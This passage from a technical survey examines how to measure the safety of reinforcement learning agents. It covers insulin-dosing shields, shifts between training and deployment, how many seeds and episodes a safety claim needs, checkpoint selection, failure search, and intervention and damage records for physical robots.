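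Reporting only low-glucose events would make a more harmful shield look better than the predictive one. This simpler shield follows fixed rules similar to those in commercial insulin pumps, such as stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. In type 1 diabetes, it reduced PPO-Lagrangian's low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, slightly lower than the 4.0% under the predictive shield. But it raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and the risk index from 5.5 to 9.4.

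The predictive shield depends on accurate forecasts. Its threshold of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is too high by no more than 10 with a given probability, an action the shield permits will keep glucose at or above 70 with that same probability. On held-out days, the average forecast error was 2.8 mg/dL. In a separate test by age group and condition, it ranged from 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, which is three times the margin. The proof therefore gives little assurance for those children. The shield also only makes flagged actions less likely, so the agent can still take them.

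A shield can't fully compensate for a bad policy, because it chooses among actions that the policy proposes. For example, PCPO's time in range stayed below 46% in all three conditions. Shields can also prevent an agent from completing its task. When Kenton and colleagues added a classifier at deployment to block dangerous moves, fewer agents entered the lava. But agents trained on more than 100 layouts solved fewer new layouts than they did without the classifier, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

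### Other changes between training and use

A new patient is only one reason behaviour can change after training. Switching exploration off changes an agent's actions even in a familiar environment, and an agent that keeps learning may forget how to avoid a danger. The environment can also change. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a change to a single gridworld cell as a major shift, because a policy trained on one layout may depend on that cell being free.

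In robotics, the physics can change between training and testing. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, trained simulated Point and Car robots with settings for gravity, friction, mass and other properties drawn from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with settings from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The test also had more obstacles, so more than one thing changed at once, as with the diabetes patients and episode lengths.

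Their results plot return against cost rate, which makes it easy to spot agents that are safe only because they do little. CPO kept its cost rate low under the new physics but lost much of its return. The team's method, which combines a training penalty with a shield that estimates the current physics as the robot moves, did well on both measures. The shield ran its full safety check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task. The researchers recommend reporting this rate together with failure cases, because a sudden increase could warn an operator that the robot has left the conditions in which the shield is reliable.

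The gap can also come from errors in the simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. It used a standard method, *domain randomization*, for comparison. This method trains one policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, like training on many patients instead of one. Policies trained this way met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines.

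Averaging cost over simulators can contribute to this. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a policy has a cost of 10 in nine versions of the simulator and 150 in the tenth. Its average cost is 24, so it meets the limit in training. If the real robot behaves like the tenth version, its cost will be six times the limit.

SPiDR adds a penalty in situations where the simulators disagree. If $c$ is the ordinary cost and $v$ is the variance in the simulators' predictions of what will happen next, the agent trains with the cost

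$$\tilde c = c + \lambda v ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome is uncertain, even if they look safe on average. With this change, the policies met the cost limit on both machines. On the race car they also performed better than the standard ones, which often overshot the target. The evidence comes from five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot, so it can't rule out occasional failures.

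In both studies, safe results in training didn't guarantee safe results elsewhere. The diabetes agents trained on one patient, while the standard policies in the SPiDR experiments trained on many simulated variations, so a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. SPiDR reduced the problem by changing the training. The diabetes shield didn't change the policy, so it is the only one of the two methods that a designer who can't retrain a policy can use.

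### Counting catastrophes during adaptation

An agent can also keep learning in its new setting, but then the evaluation has to include the harm it does while adapting. Return is a poor warning signal here because, as Tomashevskiy notes, after a change a policy can become unsafe before its long-run performance drops noticeably.

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first trained agents in varied simulated environments, where catastrophes didn't count against them. Each agent then had a short period to adapt to a new environment, and the researchers reported the cumulative number of catastrophes in that period.

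In one task, a simulated car has to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. During pretraining, the car's width varied from 0.05 to 0.1 units. The hardest test used a car 0.2 units wide and allowed ten episodes of adaptation. The method, CARL, trains several models of how the car moves and avoids actions that many of them predict will end in a collision. CARL collided much less often than the other methods, which hit the edge in nearly every episode, and its collision rate fell as it adapted. It drove more slowly and took wider turns.

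A collision ends the episode, so ten episodes can contain at most ten collisions. Because of this limit, the count barely distinguished the methods in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. After pretraining on poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode with poles at least 1.5 units long. CARL still earned more reward because it kept the pole up for longer. The number of steps before each failure would have shown this difference directly.

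The reward measure has a weakness too, because it can never fall. Zhang and colleagues took each agent's best reward in any adaptation episode so far and averaged it over ten seeds. A car that completes the turn once and crashes nine times gets the same score as one that completes it equally well ten times, so the reward has to appear next to the count.

Counts are also hard to compare between tasks. In one task, a robot hand rotates two balls over 15 adaptation "episodes" of 35 attempts each. It could therefore drop a ball 525 times, while the car could crash only ten times.

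Leaving out pretraining is reasonable if it happens entirely in a simulator, but would be misleading for a robot that pretrained on a real test track, particularly since one of the methods compared with CARL had 20 times as many pretraining episodes.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) allows constraint violations in simulated training, but every policy the agent uses in the real environment must have an expected cost within the limit. The paper thus holds adaptation to the same strict standard that *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets for learning.

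## How many runs and episodes a claim of safety needs

A simulated test can easily include thousands of episodes, unlike a test on a real robot. A perfect record over 10,000 episodes is good evidence that the tested policies are safe, but much weaker evidence that the same training method would produce safe policies again.

### Ten thousand clean flights

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares eight methods on two simulated tasks in which an agent that follows its given path exactly will break the safety rule. In the first, a vehicle is given a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. In the second, a quadrotor is given a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but it must stay below a ceiling at 3 metres.

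The paper's own method first trains a backup policy, which steers the vehicle back to a region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. A safety layer then changes each action as little as possible while ensuring that the backup policy can still return the vehicle to that region. One variant uses a hand-designed backup. Two other methods, model predictive shielding and CBF-RL, also use a shield during the test. Of the remaining four, which have no shield, two subtract a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each unsafe step, and the other two, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, train with a cost limit of zero.

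The researchers trained each method with ten seeds. During training, they periodically tested the policy on ten episodes and used these tests to choose one checkpoint per seed. They then ran each chosen checkpoint for 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 episodes per method.

| Method | Safe episodes, lane | Safe episodes, loop | Worst seed, loop | Typical position error, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
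| Learned backup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1.14 m |
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 47.3% | 0% | 1.00 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 58.6% | 0% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 70.0% | 0% | 10.62 m |

On the loop, all four methods with a shield stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 flights. To see what such a record is worth, suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, independently each time. The chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

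$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 10,000 clean episodes, the limit is about 0.0003. A loop takes about 2.1 seconds, so even this limit allows one ceiling crossing about every two hours of continuous looping.

The limit of 0.0003 applies to the average failure rate of the ten policies. A designer will probably deploy only one of them, and each flew only 1,000 times, so the limit for that policy is 0.003. The ten policies also shared the same 1,000 starting states. If one of those states is easy for all ten policies, ten flights from it without a failure provide little more evidence than one. Both limits apply only to flights like those in the test. The simulated quadrotor never flew in gusts of wind, for example.

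### Will the next training run be safe?

Someone who reads the paper and trains a new agent will get an eleventh policy, which nobody has tested. The evidence about this policy consists of ten training runs, however many times each one flew. If a share $u$ of all training runs produces an unsafe policy, the chance that $n$ runs are all safe is $(1-u)^n$, so the 95% upper limit is

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

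| Training runs, all safe | Upper limit on the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that goes wrong in a quarter of its runs could therefore still produce ten safe seeds. Testing each policy on a million episodes instead of 1,000 would make us more certain that those ten policies are safe, but the share of the method's runs that go wrong could still be as high as 26%.

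CPO's results on the loop show how much safety can depend on the seed. Its overall safety was 70.0%, and its worst seed scored 0%. These figures and its other published averages are consistent with seven policies that never crossed the ceiling and three that crossed it in every flight. If that is what happened, one flight per seed would have revealed nearly as much as 1,000.

Three seeds can easily miss a failure that occurs in only some runs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which a language model rewrites learning algorithms, reports a task where a car either climbs out of a valley, for a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. The new algorithm succeeded with eight of ten seeds and averaged −144.9. An earlier set of three seeds had two failures and averaged −178.6, which made the algorithm look worse. Three seeds are more likely to include no failures and make an algorithm look better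 than it is. With a failure rate of 20%, this happens 51% of the time.

A proof can give assurance that ten seeds can't. In the lane task, the penalty of 1,000 and the learned backup both have a perfect record. For the penalty method, the ten seeds are the only evidence about the next run, and the same method crossed the ceiling in a few flights on the loop. For the learned backup, the researchers prove that the safety layer keeps the vehicle safe whatever task policy training produces, provided that its equations of motion are correct and it starts where the backup can recover. The ten seeds mainly check that the code does what the proof assumes. The proof covers the policy only with the safety layer in place. When the researchers removed the layer from their best-tracking quadrotor policy, it crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 flights.

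### Seeds, episodes and test maps

Recent guidance broadly agrees that claims about a method need several training runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, allows a single seed for some measurements, if the variation within the run shows that other seeds would give nearly the same number. It does not allow a single seed for the claim that a method is stable across runs, because stability varies with the seed. A claim that a method reliably produces safe policies needs several seeds for the same reason.

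*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses the seed rather than the episode as its unit of evidence, and it reports every seed, including one that collapsed. But it has only five seeds, so even if all five were safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe seeds would be 45%.

To measure how much extra seeds help, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final score. The half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell only slowly. They chose to use ten seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. These intervals describe the average score, and five seeds can be enough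 to estimate that average but too few to reveal rare unsafe runs. If one run in ten is unsafe, 59% of five-seed experiments will include no unsafe runs.

Comparing how often two methods go wrong takes far more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory on small maps, and counts a run as successful if the agent learned the task. The study would need 93 seeds to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in success rate, and 369 to detect a difference of 5 points. Judging each run "safe" or "unsafe" also allows only two outcomes, so comparisons of safety are likely to need similar numbers. The study also found that claims about unfamiliar maps require more test maps rather than more seeds. The diabetes agents had the same problem, since another hundred training runs on patient 1 would have provided no evidence about patient 2.

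With enough seeds, a paper can directly estimate the risk that a new run will fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each method with 50 seeds and gives an interval for the probability that a new seed will reach the second phase of its task in most test episodes. When all 50 seeds did so, the interval was 92.9% to 100%. The lower end allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%, slightly more than the 6% in the table above, because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

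### Averages that leave out the worst runs

The usual way to summarise results from several seeds comes from research on return. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They drew small random sets of these runs to see how much a typical published score depends on luck. The standard summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, while most papers used three to five.

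They recommend the interquartile mean, calculated over the pooled runs from all games. A game with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, but not this one. The interquartile mean also varies much less than the median from one set of runs to the next.

They show the remaining uncertainty with a *bootstrap* interval. The computer draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the set's interquartile mean, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals work well with ten runs per game but are too narrow with three. Patterson and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap by default, though they note that it generally needs more data than other methods to give a tight interval.

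The interquartile mean suits return but can hide a dangerous run, because it drops the worst quarter of runs. The gridworld curves that left out such runs have the same weakness. With ten seeds, a common version of the calculation drops the two lowest and the two highest, so the interquartile mean could be 100% even if two policies crashed in every episode. CPO appears to have had three such policies on the loop, so one remained in the average. Its interquartile mean was 83.3%, although only 70.0% of its flights were safe.

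The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when every seed is safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports an interval from 100% to 100% for the methods with a perfect record, because resampling ten safe seeds can never produce an unsafe one. Three safe seeds would give the same interval. The upper limit of 26% on the chance of an unsafe seed better describes what ten safe seeds establish.

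Other summaries make the dangerous runs visible. The table applies several to CPO on the loop, assuming the split of seven safe policies and three unsafe ones.

| Measure | CPO on the loop |
|---|---|
| Safe flights overall | 70.0% |
| Interquartile mean over seeds | 83.3% |
| Median seed | 100% |
| Worst seed | 0% |
| Average of the three worst seeds | 0% |
| Share of unsafe seeds | 30% (95% interval: 7% to 65%) |

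The worst seed's result is the simplest measure, and the study reports it for every method. It tends to get worse as researchers train more runs, so a method tested with ten seeds can look less safe than an equally safe one tested with three. If one run in ten is unsafe, the worst of three seeds is unsafe 27% of the time and the worst of ten is unsafe 65% of the time.

An average over the worst fifth of runs avoids most of this bias, but with ten seeds it includes only two policies. The share of unsafe seeds most directly estimates the chance that the next run will be unsafe, and it comes with a meaningful interval, but it requires a threshold. With the penalty of 1,000, the worst quadrotor policy crossed the ceiling in 0.2% of flights, which some designers would accept and others wouldn't. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting *performance profiles*, which show the share of runs that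 score above each possible value, so readers can choose their own threshold. A profile of safety rates would show three of CPO's ten runs at the bottom, whatever threshold the reader prefers.

### Choosing a checkpoint

All these summaries describe the checkpoints that the researchers chose, so the way they choose matters too. A ten-episode test is as noisy as a short window over training. A checkpoint that is unsafe in 5% of episodes passes it without a failure with probability

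$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 .$$

Suppose a designer saves 20 checkpoints while training a delivery robot, and each is unsafe in 5% of episodes. If each is tested for 10 episodes, about 12 will pass with no unsafe episodes. Picking the one with the highest return from those may even favour recklessness, because a robot that takes risks delivers faster. The perfect test result doesn't show whether the chosen checkpoint is safe or was lucky.

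A second test with new episodes solves this problem. The same checkpoint has practically no chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a failure, so the long test in the quadrotor study would have exposed it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) builds this separation into its algorithm, which searches one part of the data for a promising policy and uses the other part only for a safety test. The new policy replaces the existing one only if it passes this test. Because the algorithm compares so many policies, it would tend to find one that looked good by chance if it used the same data for both steps.

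The same bias affects other kinds of selection. *RLDISCOVER* picked the best of many candidate algorithms and then tested the winners again. On seven of nine tasks, the winner scored lower in the new test than it had during selection. For language models, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reusing the selection questions for the final test can overstate the benefit of choosing a checkpoint. It recommends making the final choice of checkpoint before an independent evaluation.

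Some researchers avoid choosing a checkpoint by always reporting the final policy. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions* reports the policy at 200,000 steps, and the main CRAX results also use the final policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues object that the final policy can be considerably worse than the best one from the same run, and recommend using separate validation episodes to choose a policy, within a fixed computing budget. They studied return, but cost can also get worse late in training. Either approach is sound if the paper states which one it uses and the designer follows it. A clean test or a proof for one policy is not evidence about another policy from the same run.

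The count for training has to include every version of the policy that acted, even those after the chosen checkpoint, because choosing a checkpoint doesn't undo the harm that other versions caused. On a real robot, the count also has to include the selection tests, because testing 20 checkpoints for ten episodes each adds 200 deliveries, some of them by bad policies.

The safety columns in the quadrotor study cover only the chosen checkpoints. This matters little for the learned backup, because its safety layer was also active during training. But an agent with a penalty of 1,000 receives the penalty only after it has left the lane, so its perfect record in the lane task doesn't show how often it left the lane while learning.

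### Searching for failures

Even a long random test may miss a rare failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, starting from varied poses. After up to 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a random test needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training run. They also tested 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test couldn't rank those 36.

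Their alternative uses the training record. Early versions of an agent fall often, and probably in situations that are also difficult for the final version. The researchers trained a neural network on these early falls to predict the chance of failure from the starting pose and the stage of training. The search draws many starting poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure:

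| Task | Random tests | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |

One fall in 33 episodes is not the agent's failure rate, because the search deliberately picks hard cases. To recover the true rate, each failure needs a weight:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the agent fails in test $t$ and 0 otherwise, $p(x_t)$ is how often the starting situation $x_t$ occurs in normal use, and $q(x_t)$ is how often the tester picks it. If the tester picks a pose 100 times as often as it normally occurs, a fall from that pose counts as one hundredth of a fall. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

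The method depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situations as its predecessors. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may rate those situations as safe, and the estimate will often be too low. A simpler search, which repeats the exact situations where the agent failed in training, is even more likely to miss new weaknesses. One humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell from other poses. So a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it has already found failures in comparable agents.

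### Checking whole regions of inputs

Another approach is to check the agent's decisions without running any episodes. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, started from written rules for a small wheeled robot. One rule is that the robot must turn right if one obstacle is close on its left and another is in front, wherever its target is. The rule defines a region of possible sensor readings. Their program splits this region into smaller and smaller pieces until it can determine whether the robot obeys the rule in each one. The *safe rate* is the share of the region where it does.

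The safe rate was compared throughout training with the share of trips in which the robot reached its target. The safe rate was high at first because the untrained robot hardly moved. Later both measures rose together. After a long period of success, the safe rate dropped while the success rate stayed high, because the robot had started to take shorter routes that passed closer to obstacles. A designer who looked only at successful trips would have had no reason to prefer the earlier, safer checkpoints.

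The safe rate gives every combination of sensor readings the same weight, although some hardly ever occur, so it isn't the probability of a safe trip. If the robot breaks the rule in 2% of the region, the real risk could be zero or very high, depending on how often those readings occur on its route. The result also isn't a proof, because the program tests sample points in each piece and takes the highest and lowest outputs as the limits, so it can miss a violation between the points. Corsi and colleagues accept this because strict verification was several times slower on a standard benchmark, and they wanted to compare many checkpoints.

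Covering a region also becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tested its lane-keeping backup from a grid of almost 5 million states, which was possible because only three numbers describe the vehicle's state. The learned backup returned safely within one second from 33% of them, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. The paper's quadrotor has a state of ten numbers. A grid with only 100 values for each would have $10^{20}$ points, so the paper instead tested 3,584 states near the planned flight path. The learned backup recovered from 84% of these, but from only 69% of those just below the ceiling.

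## Robots that learn in the physical world: interventions, resets and violations per success

A random test of 330,000 episodes is practical for a simulated humanoid. At ten seconds an episode, the same test would take a physical robot 38 days of continuous operation, and somebody would have to pick it up after every fall. The training record is therefore often the largest source of evidence about a physical robot. It is also a record of real harm, because each violation can break equipment or injure someone. Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that they prevented falls only in simulation, and they leave hardware testing to future work.

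Physical damage also carries over from one episode to the next. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026), a platform for reinforcement learning research, wore holes in its feet as it learned. A count of falls would not capture this damage, which changes the body the agent is learning to control.

### Recovery RL and its ratio

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides the agent's work between two policies. The task policy learns only to maximise reward. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates how likely each proposed action is to lead to a violation, giving less weight to violations further in the future. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead and steers the robot back to a safer state.

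They tested the method on six simulated tasks and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles in between. A violation ended the episode. The researchers plotted cumulative successes and cumulative violations, and combined them into one number. After $S$ successes and $V$ violations, it is

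$$\text{ratio} = \frac{S+1}{V+1} .$$

In simulation, with ten seeds per method, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the surgical robot, with three runs per method, it was about three times as high. A higher ratio can come from more successes or fewer violations, and the separate plots show that Recovery RL generally had both on the robot.

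The added ones prevent division by zero, but they have odd effects on small counts:

| Robot | Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails as often as it succeeds | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Slow | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Busy | 1,000 | 100 | 9.9 |
| Slow, no violations | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Slow, no violations, longer run | 100 | 0 | 101 |

With no violations, the ratio is the number of successes plus one, so it rises for as long as the run continues. The first violation halves it, from 101 to 50.5 in the last row. Another 101 successes restore the old score but don't undo any damage the violation caused. The busy robot scores nearly twice as high as the slow one, although both had one violation for every ten successes and the busy robot did 100 times as much harm.

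Averaging the ratio over runs distorts it further. Suppose ten runs each have 200 successes, and nine of them have 19 violations while the tenth has none. The ratio is about 10 for each of the nine and 201 for the tenth, so the average is 29, which is far from the ratio of any single run.

Violations per success, $V/S$, is easier to use. It is zero for a robot with successes and no violations, and 0.1 for both the slow and the busy robot. If that rate holds, an operator who needs 500 more successes can expect about 50 violations. But successes still offset harm in this measure, so a report also has to give the total number of violations next to it.

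As with DEA-RRL, neither measure covers violations from before the count began. Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the safety critic on 6,000 steps with the surgical robot, collected by steering its arm towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of those steps contained violations. The main competing method on the robot used the same data, so the comparison between those two is fair. A third method didn't consider safety and had no need for the data. Its count therefore includes all its violations, while Recovery RL's leaves out the ones in that data.

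The researchers also recorded which policy was in control at each violation. In the simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, the recovery policy was already acting in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active during any violation, so a laboratory that relied on its activations as a warning would have had no notice of these collisions.

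### HIL-SERL and human corrections

A person, rather than a network, can decide when to intervene. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms this way with a system called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The study later appeared in *Science Robotics*, according to Tech Briefs.

Training starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong. The agent learns from these corrections and from its own attempts. The table shows five of the tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained an imitation method, HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar amount of correction.

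| Task | Training time | Time in robot steps | Resets | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 0.9 h | scripted | 29% | 100% |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 h | 0.6 h | scripted | 79% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 1 h | by hand | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 1.2 h | by hand | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 3 h | by hand | 2% | 100% |

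Each success rate comes from 100 trials. The third column is the time spent in robot steps, which is the number of training steps divided by the control rate of ten per second. Training time also includes scripted motions, planned stops and computation, so hourly rates of interventions or accidents would roughly double if they were based only on the time in robot steps.

The corrections prevented accidents and also helped the robot learn. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task and zero on the dashboard task. Because interventions in HIL-SERL often serve to teach the robot, a high count early in training is not evidence of danger.

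Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of an episode's steps that the human controlled, and plot a running average over 20 episodes. The average eventually fell to zero in the tasks they plotted. It gives every episode equal weight, regardless of length. If the robot works alone for 100 steps in one episode and the human controls all 20 steps of the next, the average is 50%, although the human controlled only 17% of the steps. With a window of only 20 episodes, the average can also reach zero by chance while the robot still needs occasional help.

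### What a falling intervention rate can mean

The final tests in HIL-SERL are good evidence that the agents had improved. The falling intervention rate alone would be weaker evidence. HIL-SERL instructs operators to intervene often at first and less as the policy improves, so the fall partly reflects those instructions.

The human may also have become more tolerant. On the first day, an attendant might stop a delivery robot whenever it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, but by the second week wait until it is within half a metre. The intervention rate would fall even if the robot drove exactly as before. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened significantly earlier than experienced users, who waited until closer to the point of failure. Fatigue could also delay interventions. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration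 Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the limits of constant supervision.

Differences between operators can be as large as the improvement being measured. In *I3L* (2026), an imitation learning study, three operators each supervised a robot arm for 75 episodes of hanging up a mug. The cumulative share of steps each operator controlled fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The second operator still had the highest share at the end, but that figure includes the first round, when this operator intervened most. If the three rounds had the same number of steps, the second operator controlled about 13% of steps in the last two rounds, slightly less than the third operator's 14%.

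Easier starting positions can have the same effect. When a person resets the task by hand, the belt or cable may end up in the same convenient place each time. In *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026), a robot arm put a cube in a tray in 10 out of 10 trials when a person had placed the cube, but in only 28 of 47 attempts when the cube started where the robot's previous attempt had left it.

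In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over and how to correct the robot, with a human as backup. The rate of human intervention could then fall to zero while the robot still needs frequent correction, so evaluators have to count takeovers by both the agent and the human.

The number of interventions doesn't measure violations either. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that real takeovers tended to follow a period of stalled or declining progress rather than a single bad action. A person may therefore rescue a robot that is harmlessly stuck but react too late to a sudden collision.

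*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* addressed part of this problem by using a written procedure and a single operator for all methods. The 2025 study found that the timing of interventions noticeably affected how well HIL-SERL learned. Under its procedure, the operator controls the whole of the next episode after five failures in a row. This rule makes methods easier to compare, but it also partly determines the intervention rate.

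### Two hardware studies from 2026

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) counted unsafe events, defined as excessive force or entry into a forbidden area, while a robot arm learned to plug a USB connector into a motherboard. Their safety critic estimates both the risk of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and a recovery policy takes over if either is too high. They trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions, then tested each final policy in 50 trials.

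| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety layer | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| Recovery triggered by risk alone | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| SEVI | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

SEVI had the best result in both columns, but it still caused an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. The study counts a continuous failure as one event unless someone resets the robot and it fails again. An arm that presses on the motherboard for five seconds counts as one event, whereas a cost signal would record 50 unsafe steps. These counts can't be compared with cost rates from Safety Gym.

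As with Recovery RL, some failures happened before counting began. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed trials to set SEVI's thresholds, and other failures to train its critic. SEVI had 41 fewer events per session than SERL, so a laboratory that ran only one session would have had more failures in total with SEVI. The total would be lower with SEVI only after further sessions. The early failures may also have done less damage if people staged them gently, but the count doesn't measure damage.

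Telrandhe and Sharma recorded time and human help in more detail, although their policies were trained on demonstrations and did not learn during the test. For every attempt, they logged the task, starting area, outcome, duration, joint movement and number of interventions so far. In a first session of 11 attempts, the five failures took up 56% of the time. The robot needed a person once for its six successes.

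They then compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. One kept trying as long as the cube was within reach, and the other also called for help after two failures in a row. The second rule needed twice as many interventions per success. According to the ledger, most of the extra human time was spent dealing with cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which had little to do with the rule. Someone who only counted interventions would have attributed the whole increase to the rule.

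Their clock stopped while a person helped, which gives both rules equal robot time but changes any hourly rate. A robot that needs ten two-minute interventions in an hour of wall-clock time runs for 40 minutes, so it needs 15 interventions per hour of robot time.

Shithil and Liu report unsafe events but not human resets or the operator's time. Telrandhe and Sharma report human time and use joint movement as a stand-in for wear, but their ledger omits collisions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports that a real race car stayed within its cost limit throughout learning, but roughly ten minutes of driving is too little to show how often rare accidents happen.

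### A minimal record for a physical run

A report on a physical run should contain at least these entries:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Hours | Robot time and total time, including help, repairs and pauses |
| Episodes | Every attempt, including discarded ones, with its starting position and result |
| Interventions | Number, duration and reason, and whether a person or a program took over |
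| Resets | Number and duration, and whether a person or a script did them |
| Damage | Every unsafe event and its severity, the rule for counting one, and worn or broken parts |
| Performance after the human leaves | Success and unsafe events with the policy frozen and nobody correcting it |

The record has to start with the robot's first movement, so that it includes data collection and threshold setting. It should also include discarded attempts. Telrandhe and Sharma excluded two attempts for lasting less than two seconds, and disclosed that they chose this cut-off after seeing those attempts.

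Recording the reason for each intervention shows whether the operator stepped in to prevent danger, to teach the robot, or because it was not making progress. Resets need a separate entry because they continue after corrections stop. In HIL-SERL, it is unclear how the USB connector task was reset, because the main text gives it as an example of resetting by hand while the supplement lists a scripted reset.

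The last entry requires a separate test, because some successes during training are due to a person correcting the robot. Luo and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger's training curve probably overstates its success for this reason. *ReF-HIL* (2026), whose method also learns from human corrections, tests its final policies without them.

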